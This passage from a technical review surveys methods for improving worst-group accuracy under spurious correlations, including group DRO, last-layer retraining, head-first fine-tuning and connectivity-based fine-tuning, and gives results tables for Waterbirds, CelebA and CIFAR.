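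Subsetting avoids this uneven repetition, and it did best on CelebA, with a worst-group accuracy of 74.1%. It keeps every blond man and raises their share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. Upsampling puts the same share of blond men in an average batch, so the proportions alone cannot explain why one method worked and the other did not. Training length may complicate the comparison, because an epoch on the subset is less than a third as long. If both methods ran for the same number of epochs, subsetting used far fewer updates.

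On Waterbirds, subsetting lowered worst-group accuracy because the larger class, landbirds, includes a small group pictured on water. Cutting the landbirds to the number of waterbirds keeps only about 56 of the 184 images in that group. The network needs these images to learn not to rely on the cue, because they conflict with it.

LaBonte and colleagues therefore combined subsetting and upsampling. Their method, mixture balancing, removes some examples from the larger class, then upsamples the smaller class until the two are equal. On Waterbirds, the best version left two landbirds for every waterbird and kept about 111 landbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy was 81.1%, compared with 79.9% for upsampling. On CivilComments, a three-to-one ratio gave 77.6%, also better than the other methods. On CelebA, mixture balancing did not beat subsetting, but worst-group accuracy fell much less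 during training than with upsampling.

The benefit of a larger network also depended on balancing. LaBonte and colleagues compared networks with between 3.4 million and roughly 100 million weights. With a suitable balancing method, increasing the size raised worst-group accuracy by up to 12 points among networks that could fit the training data perfectly, and by up to 40 points among those that could not. Without balancing, or with the wrong method, worst-group accuracy stayed flat or fell as size increased. Average accuracy on the training distribution rose with size in every case, so a rise in average accuracy did not mean that worst-group accuracy had also improved.

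### Regularisation with group labels

If every training example is labelled with its group as well as its class, training can directly target the group with the highest average loss. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises that group's loss instead of the average over all examples. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues found that this often makes little difference to a large network unless something stops it from fitting the training data perfectly. A network that fits every example has almost no loss on any group, so both objectives are already close to their minimum.

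They tried two remedies with ResNet-50 on the image datasets. One was to raise the coefficient of the L2 penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds and 0.1 on CelebA. The other was early stopping, which ends training after a small number of epochs. They also tested BERT on MultiNLI, a language inference dataset in which negation words are a cue for contradiction. Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy on test data, in per cent:

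| Dataset | Regularisation | Ordinary training | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 97.3 / 60.0 | 97.4 / 76.9 |
| Waterbirds | Strong L2 penalty | 95.7 / 21.3 | 96.6 / 84.6 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 93.8 / 6.7 | 93.2 / 86.0 |
| CelebA | Standard | 94.8 / 41.1 | 94.7 / 41.1 |
| CelebA | Strong L2 penalty | 95.8 / 37.8 | 93.5 / 86.7 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 94.6 / 25.0 | 91.8 / 88.3 |
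| MultiNLI | Standard | 82.5 / 65.7 | 82.0 / 66.4 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 82.8 / 66.0 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On the image datasets, regularisation reduced worst-group accuracy under ordinary training but improved it under group DRO. A network that cannot fit every example must make some errors, and ordinary training puts them in the smallest groups because these hardly affect the average. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, the ordinary network got only 35.7% of its worst training group right. Group DRO prevents this, and regularisation then helps good results on the worst training group carry over to test data. With group DRO on both image datasets, early stopping gave slightly higher worst-group accuracy than the strong penalty, but average accuracy was one to four points lower.

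This seems to contradict the later result that L2 penalties made ordinary training more robust. The size of the penalty may explain the difference. Barsbey and colleagues used coefficients of at most 0.075, and their networks generally trained until they had fitted all the examples, including those that conflicted with the cue. A coefficient of 1.0 stopped the Waterbirds network from fitting the conflicting examples at all. The kind of network matters too, since a stronger L2 penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI.

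Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test data. In the Waterbirds network that Sagawa and colleagues trained with group DRO and a strong penalty, this drop was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. They therefore proposed adding C/√n to each group's training loss, where n is the number of examples in the group and C is a constant to tune. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training gives more weight to the smaller group.

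More recent comparisons show a similar trade-off on CelebA. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, collected results for several methods, again with average accuracy first:

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.1 / 69.1 | 95.1 / 62.6 | 91.3 / 82.6 |
| Resampling | 89.4 / 77.7 | 92.0 / 87.4 | 91.2 / 85.6 |
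| Group DRO | 88.8 / 78.6 | 91.4 / 89.0 | 91.0 / 85.6 |
| PDE | 92.4 / 90.3 | 92.4 / 91.0 | 87.4 / 78.1 |
| SCER | 92.1 / 91.2 | 92.7 / 91.4 | 91.6 / 86.7 |

PDE starts training on part of the data and gradually adds the rest. Park and colleagues' method, SCER, adds loss terms computed from the network's internal features. On CelebA, group DRO gained 26 points on the worst group and lost 3.7 on average, while SCER gained 29 and lost 2.4. PDE was nearly as good as SCER on the first two datasets but did worse than ordinary training on both measures on MetaShift, another image benchmark.

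The Waterbirds column shows no trade-off, probably because its averages, unlike those of Sagawa and colleagues, do not weight the groups by their share of the training data. That would also explain why ordinary training averages only 84.1% in this column, compared with 97.3% in their results.

### Which settings change the learned features

A setting can raise worst-group accuracy by giving the network better features or by making its last layer weight the existing features differently. In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured worst-group accuracy before and after retraining only the last layer of each network on held-out, group-balanced data, to separate these two effects. The accuracy after retraining indicates how well a linear classifier can recover the core feature from what the network has learned.

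On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO and early stopping. With new last layers, the two networks scored 91.1% and 90.0%. Across six image and text datasets, no group-robust or reweighting method beat ordinary training by more than one or two points once the networks had new last layers, so most of these methods' advantage had come from the last layer.

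Early stopping and weight decay followed the same pattern. Izmailov and colleagues found that reweighted networks got worse on some datasets as training continued, as in the class-balancing experiments, but with a new last layer the late versions did about as well as the early ones. On CelebA, the network trained without weight decay had a worst-group accuracy about five points below that of the best setting, but with a new last layer it had the highest. These networks still encoded the core feature, but their original last layers made poor use of it.

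Architecture and pretraining did change the features. Across dozens of networks per dataset, those with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, except on chest X-rays. The original last layer could obscure this pattern. On CelebA before retraining, a ResNet-101 had the best worst-group accuracy, only 51%, although its average accuracy of 95.5% was lower than the 96.2% of a larger ConvNeXt network. After retraining, large ConvNeXt networks reached worst-group accuracies of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA.

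Some of these features come mostly from pretraining, not from the benchmark. With only a new last layer, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group. Fine-tuning the whole network on Waterbirds before replacing the last layer raised this to 92.9%. For one large ConvNeXt network, the same step raised accuracy from 94.0% to 94.3%. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of feature learning, especially after large-scale pretraining.

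Data augmentation, which alters training images at random, sometimes damaged the features. On Waterbirds, erasing random blocks lowered worst-group accuracy after retraining, possibly because a block can cover a whole bird but rarely covers the whole background. On satellite photographs, blending pairs of images lowered this accuracy from 42% to 30%.

The learning rate may be an exception among the training settings. Barsbey and colleagues report that higher rates made neurons in the second-to-last layer respond more selectively to the correct class, which suggests that the features themselves changed. But they trained most of their networks from scratch, whereas Izmailov and colleagues mostly started from pretrained ones. More selective neurons also don't necessarily make the core feature easier for a last layer to use, and a low-rate network may already contain a core feature that a new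 last layer could use. Retraining the last layers of both low-rate and high-rate networks on the same cue-balanced data would show how much of the gap in robustness remains.

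## Retraining only some of the layers

If a network has learned the core feature and only its last layer weights it badly, the other layers can stay as they are. Kirichenko and colleagues built a method on this idea in 2022. They call it deep feature reweighting, and most later work calls it last-layer retraining. The method freezes the other layers, so they need no learning rate and retraining cannot damage their features. If those layers have mixed a response to the spurious cue into every feature, though, retraining the last layer cannot remove it.

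### Fitting a new last layer

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the whole network on the original data in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Take held-out data with group labels. Keep every example from the smallest group and draw equally many at random from each of the others.
3. Run these examples through the frozen network and record the inputs to its last layer. In a ResNet-50 these are 2,048 numbers per image. Rescale each to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
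4. Discard the old last layer and fit a new one by logistic regression with an L1 penalty, which sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the resulting weights.

The smallest group limits the size of the retraining set. On Waterbirds, the set has about 500 images. On CelebA, where blond men make up 1% of the images, four equal groups can include only about 4% of the held-out data. With so few examples and so many features, removing the penalty lowered worst-group accuracy from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

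The table gives average and then worst-group accuracy, in per cent. The averages weight each group by its share of the training data.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | New last layer | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 98.1 / 74.9 | 94.2 / 92.9 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 95.3 / 46.9 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 65.9 | 82.1 / 74.7 | 81.4 / 77.7 |
| CivilComments | 92.1 / 55.6 | 87.2 / 70.1 | 88.9 / 69.9 |

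A new last layer roughly matched group DRO, which needs group labels for all the training data. Average accuracy fell by about four points on both image datasets. The drop comes from ignoring a cue that helps on the original distribution and from fitting 2,048 weights to a few hundred images. Damaged features cannot have contributed, because the features did not change.

Retraining more of the network made things worse. Kirichenko and colleagues reset the last one, the last two, the last block or all of the layers to random weights and trained them on the same kind of balanced data. Worst-group accuracies were:

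| Layers retrained | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.1 | 88.3 |
| Last two layers | 93.1 | 87.2 |
| Last block | 90.7 | 83.0 |
| All layers | 35.6 | 77.8 |

The bottom row shows how much accuracy is lost when every layer is reset to random weights and clean data are scarce. Fine-tuning the whole network on the balanced data from ImageNet weights instead gave 89.3% and 84.4%, still below the result of retraining only the last layer.

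Retraining the last layer can help even if the network saw no cue-conflicting examples in the first round of training. When Kirichenko and colleagues removed the minority groups from that round, worst-group accuracy was 31.9% on Waterbirds and 21.7% on CelebA. Fitting new last layers on a balanced subset of the training data raised it to 89.9% and 89.0%, respectively.

On CelebA, this surprisingly beat a network that had also trained on the blond men, which reached only 80.7% with a last layer fitted on the same kind of subset. This is likely because that network had partly memorised those images, so their features no longer resembled the features of new images of blond men. The last layer should therefore be retrained on clean data that the network has not already fitted.

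### Where frozen features fall short

The more strongly a spurious cue correlates with the class in the first round of training, the less a new last layer can recover. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small network on coloured digits and varied how often the colour matched the class. A network trained without this correlation scored 94.5% on its worst group.

| Colour matches class | Ordinary training | New last layer |
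|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1 | 93.8 |
| 95% | 40.8 | 91.6 |
| 99.5% | 0.0 | 80.4 |
| 100% | 0.0 | 77.3 |

Reliance on texture is harder to change by retraining only the last layer. When the shape and texture of an image point to different classes, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet classifies by shape only 21.4% of the time. Fitting a new last layer on a version of ImageNet without the usual textures raised this to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Training a whole network from scratch on the same altered images gave 81.4% shape decisions and 60.3% accuracy. Fitting the last layer on a mixture of ordinary and altered images gave a better trade-off, with 30.6% shape decisions and 74.5% accuracy, but this is still a small increase in the network's use of shape.

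A network can also have good worst-group accuracy while still relying on a cue. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions, with a patch as the cue. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but accuracy on benign lesions without a patch dropped significantly. The paper questions whether retraining the last layer is enough to stop the network from using any unwanted features.

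### How a random head distorts good features

Updating every layer at once has its own drawback when the last layer, or head, is new. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analysed this in a two-layer linear network. The network computes v·(Bx), where the matrix B turns the input x into features and the head v turns the features into a prediction. The true outputs have the same form, v*·(B*x), and pretraining has already brought B close to B*. The training inputs cover only some directions of the input space, while the shifted test data cover all of them.

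The gradient of the squared loss with respect to B is a product that ends in the matrix of training inputs, so it is zero in any direction orthogonal to all of those inputs, just as the gradient for the weight on an absent cue is zero. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features only in the directions that the training data cover. Meanwhile, the head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

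A made-up example with one feature shows how this happens. Let the feature be b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with pretrained weights b₁ = b₂ = 1, and let the true output be x₁ + x₂. A head of v = 1 would then give the correct output for every input. In the training data, x₂ is always 0, and the head starts at v = 0.

- If only the head trains, v rises to 1 and every prediction is right, including those for inputs with x₂.
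- If everything trains in very small steps, v and b₁ rise together until v·b₁ = 1. Along the way b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, so training ends at v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The network fits the training data perfectly, but its response to x₂ is 21% too small.

Early stopping does not help, because the response to x₂ is right only when v = 1, and at that point b₁ would be 1.41 and the response to x₁ would be 41% too large. A smaller learning rate does not help either, because the calculation already assumes vanishingly small steps.

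Kumar and colleagues prove a general version of this. Throughout full fine-tuning, the error on shifted data stays above a bound that grows with the head's initial misalignment, |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, where v₀ is the starting head. The bound is weaker when the pretrained features are worse. As the features approach perfection, the error on shifted data from training only the head becomes vanishingly small compared with the error from full fine-tuning. On unshifted data, full fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because only full fine-tuning can correct them.

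The bound suggests training the head first and then the whole network, starting from that head. In the example, the second stage would start at v = 1 with no error, so the weights would not change. The proof covers only perfect features, for which training the head alone would already be enough, so the evidence for imperfect features is experimental.

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods by training on six datasets and testing on ten shifted test sets. For each method, they tried several learning rates and kept the one that did best on unshifted validation data. The table shows the average accuracies and one example, in which they trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL, another photo collection with nearly the same classes.

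| Method | Unshifted average | Shifted average | CIFAR-10 | STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, new head | 85.1 | 59.3 | 97.3 | 82.4 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 91.8 | 85.1 |
| Head first, then whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 | 97.5 | 90.7 |

Head-first fine-tuning had the best average on both measures, so the trade-off largely disappeared here. Full fine-tuning with a new head beat head-only training on only two of the ten shifted sets, both of which closely resemble the original data. Using the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point raised full fine-tuning's average to only 61.3%, while head-only training reached 67.1% when tuned the same way.

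Measurements of the features support training the head first more strongly than they support the exact mechanism proposed to explain why it helps. On a set of animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of unshifted images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The linear theory correctly predicts that the features of unshifted images move more, but it also predicts that features in directions the training data doesn't cover don't move at all. Training the head first cut the two distances to 0.0011 and 0.0009.

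### Both methods on the box-cue images

Lubana and colleagues applied last-layer retraining and head-first fine-tuning to their networks that relied on a box, using the 2,500 images without boxes. The CIFAR-10 accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Training images with a box | Method | No box | Matching box | Random box | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Last layer | 71.6 | 95.1 | 36.3 | 57.1 |
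| 60% | Head first | 70.6 | 88.1 | 21.0 | 70.7 |
| 70% | Last layer | 70.9 | 95.8 | 29.9 | 65.8 |
| 70% | Head first | 69.6 | 87.3 | 18.7 | 72.5 |
| 80% | Last layer | 65.1 | 81.8 | 27.0 | 53.2 |
| 80% | Head first | 64.4 | 63.8 | 18.8 | 48.0 |
| 90% | Last layer | 59.3 | 70.7 | 24.6 | 40.7 |
| 90% | Head first | 59.7 | 56.6 | 19.8 | 37.8 |

With both methods, the networks still relied heavily on the box. A random box halves the accuracy of the network in the top row. By the estimate used earlier for plain fine-tuning, that network follows the box on about 52% of images, and its head-first counterpart does so on about 67%.

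Plain fine-tuning at the medium learning rate was usually the better choice. It beat head-first fine-tuning on both unshifted and randomised-cue accuracy in all twelve combinations of three datasets and four cue frequencies. It beat last-layer retraining on both measures in ten of the twelve. The exceptions were CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60% or 70% of the images, where last-layer retraining had higher randomised-cue accuracy, but its accuracy without the box was four to five points lower.

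Part of that drop in unshifted accuracy probably comes from discarding the old last layer. In those two cases, the old layer was trained on far more images without a box than its replacement. Head-first fine-tuning starts from the same replacement, which may be why its unshifted accuracy is also low.

### Why the clean set decides the outcome

The two experiments used different kinds of clean data, which may explain why last-layer retraining produced a large gain on Waterbirds but failed on boxes. Lubana and colleagues describe the method as relying on a dataset known not to contain the cue, while Kirichenko and colleagues fitted their last layers on cue-balanced sets.

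Suppose the frozen layers provide two features, f₁ = x_n + 3x_c and f₂ = x_n, where x_n is the core feature and x_c is the cue, as in the earlier two-weight model. The first feature mixes the two, like a unit that responds to both a cat's shape and the box position associated with cats. The second is the core feature alone, which is all a robust classifier needs.

On images without the cue, f₁ and f₂ are identical, so a new last layer trained on them from zero gives both features the same weight a. Its score is a(2x_n + 3x_c), which classifies every clean image correctly but every image with a misleading cue incorrectly. On a cue-balanced set, f₁ often points to the wrong label. Its weight settles at about 0.12 while the weight on f₂ keeps growing, and a misleading cue soon stops changing the predictions. The frozen features are the same for both training sets, but only the cue-balanced set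 contains the information needed to choose between f₁ and f₂.

The earlier experiment with grey backgrounds, in which Kirichenko and colleagues trained whole networks, includes a comparison close to this one (worst-group accuracy, in per cent):

| Backgrounds in training | Grey backgrounds | Real backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Usually match the bird | 93.7 | 73.8 |
| Always grey (cue-absent) | 95.5 | 75.2 |
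| Unrelated to the bird (cue-balanced) | 94.7 | 91.9 |

All three networks recognise birds about equally well. Backgrounds misled the network trained without them almost as easily as the one trained on misleading backgrounds, although some of the first network's errors may come from unfamiliar scenery rather than from reliance on the background as a cue.

This also limits how far the feature-distortion argument applies to spurious cues. Head-first fine-tuning protects the features the network starts with. That helps when they come from broad pretraining, but in the box test they include a strong response to the box, which the method also protects.

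The training settings are unlikely to explain the last-layer result. Lubana and colleagues trained the last layer for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 30. That rate would be very high for a whole network, but fitting a last layer on frozen features is a convex problem, so there are no loss barriers to cross. In the example with f₁ and f₂, the rate changes only the size of a, so no rate would help. An overly high rate could still have made the fit noisier and lowered accuracy on unshifted data.

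The settings matter more for head-first fine-tuning. Lubana and colleagues chose its learning rates on validation data. If those images had no boxes, the rates could have been selected only for unshifted accuracy. With boxes on 90% of the training images, head-first fine-tuning reached 19.8% accuracy when the cue was randomised, much closer to plain fine-tuning at the small rate (15.3%) than at the medium rate (49.6%). A higher rate in the second stage might have made the network more robust while damaging the features that the first stage was meant to protect.

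Other differences between the experiments could contribute. The Waterbirds networks started with ImageNet features and separated two classes, whereas the box networks learned ten classes from scratch. A direct test would be to freeze every layer of the box networks except the last, then fit that layer on 2,500 images with boxes in random positions.

### Balance in later evaluations

Some studies found that retraining the last layer helps even when the retraining data are as imbalanced as the training data. That would be hard to explain if the benefit came from balancing the data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the reason in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

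Their measurements did not support their first hypothesis, which was neural collapse, the tendency of long training to pull the features of all examples in a class towards the class average. They suspected that the old last layer would be biased because the largest groups dominate that average. Held-out examples do not collapse this way, so a new last layer fitted on them might find a more robust boundary. But collapse did not seem to occur within the usual number of epochs on four benchmarks, and the new last layer approached the expected boundary extremely slowly.

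Group balance explained the results much better. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy sharply when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, but it did not improve on ordinary training when the two sets had the same balance. Hill and colleagues also compared retraining with ordinary training at equal balance and data quantity, and the two methods' worst-group accuracies had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments.

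The same account covers methods that seem to work without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting fits the last layer on held-out data and gives each example a weight proportional to

β·e^(−γp)

where p is the probability the original network assigned to the correct class, β corrects for class size, and γ is a constant to tune. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 gets about 25 times the weight of one with p = 0.9 in the same class. A network that relies on the cue assigns low probabilities to cue-conflicting examples, so the weights partly balance the groups. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, follow a similar route, using the network's estimated uncertainty to reweight a calibration set. On a cue-absent set, neither kind of weighting has any conflicting examples to find.

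Hill and colleagues used ResNet-50 and BERT-Base, as Kirichenko and colleagues did in 2022, so their explanation is untested on much larger networks. The ConvNeXt results of Izmailov and colleagues, also from 2022, suggest that the method itself works better with larger networks that have better pretraining.

Two papers develop the method further. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) changes the linear step by whitening the features, which makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changes how the frozen network is chosen. It saves several versions during training, fits a group-balanced last layer to each, and keeps the pair with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Ranking the versions before fitting the new last layers can discard one with good features and a poor last layer. Combined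 with a new way of training the features, this selection method reached an average worst-group accuracy of 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to group labels. The earlier figures come from other papers with their own protocols, which may explain part of the gap.

### Matching the layers to the shift

The last layer is not always the right one to train. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, froze all of a network except one block of neighbouring layers and compared the blocks on seven real-world datasets. Training one well-chosen block often beat training everything, and the best block depended on the shift:

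- Image corruptions such as noise and blur favoured the first block. The objects are the same, so the later layers still work once the early ones have adapted.
- New subtypes of a class, such as unfamiliar breeds of an animal, favoured later blocks.
- A changed relation between features and labels, as in CelebA, favoured the last layer.

The reasoning is that changing layers already close to optimal for the new data can only make them worse. Last-layer retraining is therefore the right choice when the network represents the core feature and the cue separately, but a worse one when the layers below have mixed them. Konstantinov's finding that shortcut learning spreads through the whole network suggests that such mixing is common.

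Lee and colleagues also tested ways to pick the layers automatically. Training only the layers with the largest gradients relative to the size of their weights did better than training the whole network. On a cue-absent set, this rule would select the layers that most need to change to classify clean images. It could easily miss the layers that respond to the cue, since no image in the set activates that response.

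## Adding loss terms that push the model off the cue

On a clean set that lacks the cue, the ordinary loss gives no gradient to weights that respond only to the cue, whichever layers are trained. One remedy is to add loss terms that depend on the response to the cue. Lubana and colleagues did this in 2023 with connectivity-based fine-tuning, which they tested on the same networks as plain fine-tuning and last-layer retraining. The method follows from their conjecture that a loss barrier between two networks means they rely on different features. If so, moving a network's weights to the far side of a barrier should change which features it relies on.

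### The three terms

The method uses two datasets. D_N is the clean set of 2,500 images without the cue, and D_C is the original training data, in which most images have it. Let θ_C be the old weights, θ the weights in training and K the number of classes. The loss is

L = L_CE(θ; D_N) + L_B + L_I / K

- L_CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. For one image it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.
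- L_B is the barrier term, the average of |1 − L_CE(θ(t); D_C)| over random points θ(t) = (1 − t)θ + tθ_C on the straight line back to the old weights.
- L_I is the invariance term. For each class, it takes the average input to the last layer over the images in D_C and over those in D_N, and squares the distance between the two averages. It then adds up the results for all classes.

The barrier term is lowest when the loss at the chosen point is 1. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so without this target, training could keep raising the loss there indefinitely. A loss of 1 corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the correct class. Guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, so the network's predictions at that point only have to become uncertain and can still be better than guessing.

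Because the invariance term compares averages, it does not need the same image with and without a box. But it also penalises any other systematic difference between the two datasets. In these experiments both datasets came from the same collection, so the cue was the only such difference. Clean X-rays from a second hospital might also differ in contrast or patient age, and the term would push the network to ignore those differences too.

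### How the updates work

Lubana and colleagues alternate between lowering the barrier term and lowering the invariance term, while the cross-entropy keeps the network accurate on clean images. A barrier update has four steps:

1. Draw t from a bell curve centred on 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. Mix the current and old weights to get θ(t), and compute the barrier term on images from D_C.
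3. Compute the gradient with respect to the mixed weights.
4. Multiply it by 1 − t and use the result to update θ. The old weights θ_C never change.

The factor 1 − t comes from the chain rule. If θ moves by a small amount d, the mixed weights move by (1 − t)d. At t = 0.9 the mixture is mostly old weights, so the gradient is scaled by 0.1. The training code has to apply this factor explicitly, so the barrier term gets its own step.

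The bell curve is so wide that points at either end are still 61% as likely as the midpoint. Once the factor 1 − t is included, points next to the new weights have slightly more influence than the midpoint. At t = 0 the mixture is the new network itself, so part of the barrier term discourages it from fitting the data containing the cue too well.

Training lasts 20 epochs, with a learning rate that starts at 0.01 and follows a cosine schedule. The starting rate is the medium one from the plain fine-tuning experiments, so a higher starting rate cannot explain any difference between the two methods.

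### Results on the synthetic cues

The table shows accuracies in per cent after connectivity-based fine-tuning. The last two columns show the difference in percentage points from plain fine-tuning at the medium rate.

| Dataset | Training images with the cue | No cue | Matching cue | Random cue | Random image | Change, no cue | Change, random cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 60% | 74.1 | 71.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 | −1.6 | +49.8 |
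| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 67.9 | 72.5 | 68.1 | 13.1 | +0.7 | +18.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60% | 42.7 | 65.0 | 36.4 | 14.6 | −1.7 | +23.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 28.5 | 72.9 | 23.2 | 46.0 | +3.3 | +13.4 |
| Dominoes | 60% | 72.0 | 64.9 | 67.5 | 9.9 | −5.4 | +23.7 |
| Dominoes | 90% | 67.2 | 68.7 | 61.5 | 14.9 | −1.6 | +21.5 |

On CIFAR-10 with boxes on 60% of the training images, the method raised randomised-cue accuracy from 23.6% to 73.4% but lowered unshifted accuracy from 75.7% to 74.1%. With boxes on 90%, it was better on both measures (67.9% and 68.1%, compared with 67.2% and 49.6%).

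In all twelve combinations of dataset and cue frequency, randomised-cue accuracy was 12 to 50 points higher than with plain fine-tuning. Unshifted accuracy was lower in nine of them. The largest drop was on Dominoes with a cue frequency of 60%, where unshifted accuracy fell from 77.4% to 72.0% while randomised-cue accuracy rose from 43.8% to 67.5%.

The resulting networks are nearly invariant to the cue on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, although Lubana and colleagues describe them as completely invariant. On CIFAR-100, with the cue on 60% of the training images, a matching cue still raised accuracy from 42.7% to 65.0%. The earlier estimate from randomised images, adjusted for 100 classes, suggests that this network followed the cue on about 14% of images, down from 85% after plain fine-tuning. With the cue on 90% of the training images, the estimated share fell only from 57% to 45%.

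### What each term contributes

Lubana and colleagues also ran the method without the barrier term and without the invariance term. Each cell below gives accuracy with no cue, a matching cue and a random cue, for networks whose first-round data had the cue on 60% of images:

| Dataset | All three terms | Without barrier term | Without invariance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 74.1 / 71.5 / 73.4 | 75.8 / 93.0 / 69.3 | 73.4 / 69.4 / 68.8 |
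| CIFAR-100 | 42.7 / 65.0 / 36.4 | 44.7 / 99.8 / 17.5 | 43.2 / 59.4 / 36.5 |
| Dominoes | 72.0 / 64.9 / 67.5 | 77.1 / 94.9 / 63.2 | 74.2 / 40.4 / 41.8 |

The version without the barrier term had the highest unshifted accuracy of the three in eight of the twelve combinations and tied for highest in a ninth. However, its networks still relied on the cue, as their high accuracy with a matching cue shows. On CIFAR-100, they were little more robust than after plain fine-tuning.

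On the other two datasets, the invariance term alone accounted for much of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, it raised randomised-cue accuracy from 23.6% to 69.3% with no loss of unshifted accuracy. Adding the barrier term raised randomised-cue accuracy by another four points but lowered unshifted accuracy by nearly two. On Dominoes at 70%, the version without the barrier term did better on both measures (77.4% and 65.8%) than the full method (71.5% and 59.2%). The barrier term is therefore best seen as a way to trade unshifted accuracy for robustness, except on CIFAR-100, where the method hardly worked without it.

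Lubana and colleagues report that without the invariance term, a network can learn to misclassify images that contain the cue, because this is an easy way to raise the loss along the line.

This can happen in the two-weight model, which starts with a weight of 1 on the core feature and 3 on the cue. Suppose the cue matches the label in every example in D_C. The loss is convex, so no barrier can separate two sets of weights that both fit those examples. The loss at the midpoint between the old and new weights can therefore reach 1 only if the new weights fit the examples in D_C badly. If the core weight stays at 1, the cue weight has to fall to about −6.1. The new model then classifies every clean example correctly but gets every example with a matching cue wrong. An invariance term would penalise this, because the average score of each class would differ by 6.1 between the two datasets.

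The Dominoes figures fit this explanation only in part. Accuracy was about equal with matching and random clothing (40.4% and 41.8% in the table, 20.1% and 22.2% when 80% of the training images had clothing), whereas a network that avoided the class indicated by the clothing would do much worse with matching clothing. It seems that any clothing picture disrupted these networks, whichever class it indicated. However, accuracy on randomised images fell to between 6% and 7%, slightly below chance, at the two highest cue frequencies, which suggests some avoidance as well.

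In the CIFAR-10 ablations, the barrier term without the invariance term was enough to make the networks largely ignore the position of the box, which is consistent with the conjectured link between barriers and behaviour. But the barrier term also acts directly on the new network when t is near 0, and this alone could change the network's behaviour. A cleaner test would draw t only from the middle of the line and require the new network to correctly classify images that contain the cue.

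### Weaknesses of the comparison

Connectivity-based fine-tuning had access to 47,500 labelled images that plain fine-tuning did not use. Some of its advantage may come from having the cue in its fine-tuning data rather than from the form of the loss. A fairer baseline would use the same images with the boxes moved to random positions, which makes the set cue-balanced. Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images with the real trigger worked very well against backdoors. Needing the extra images is easier to justify for natural cues that can't be moved, but one still has to know which images lack the cue.

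The comparison also leaves out plain fine-tuning at a large learning rate. If that amounts to training from scratch, connectivity-based fine-tuning performs much better on CIFAR-10, but plain fine-tuning at a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 might come closer to matching it. All the reported results use ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, and cues that the experimenters added themselves.

### Training on where the model looks

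Two later methods need neither a clean set nor data sorted by cue. The first trains an image classifier to use specified parts of the picture. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, applied this mainly to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them together.

The procedure has four steps:

1. A language model lists visible features of each class, such as a long beak or wings for a bird.
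2. A segmentation model finds these features in the training images. Features that it detects in too few images of the class are dropped, and the regions of the rest form a mask S for each image.
3. A method called AttnLRP traces the classifier's output score back through the network and gives each patch p a relevance Φ_p between 0 and 1.
4. Fine-tuning raises the relevance of patches inside the mask and lowers it elsewhere.

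The loss has three parts, with weights that Elisha and colleagues kept the same for every network:

L = 0.8·(0.5·L_in + 1.2·L_out) + 0.2·L_cls

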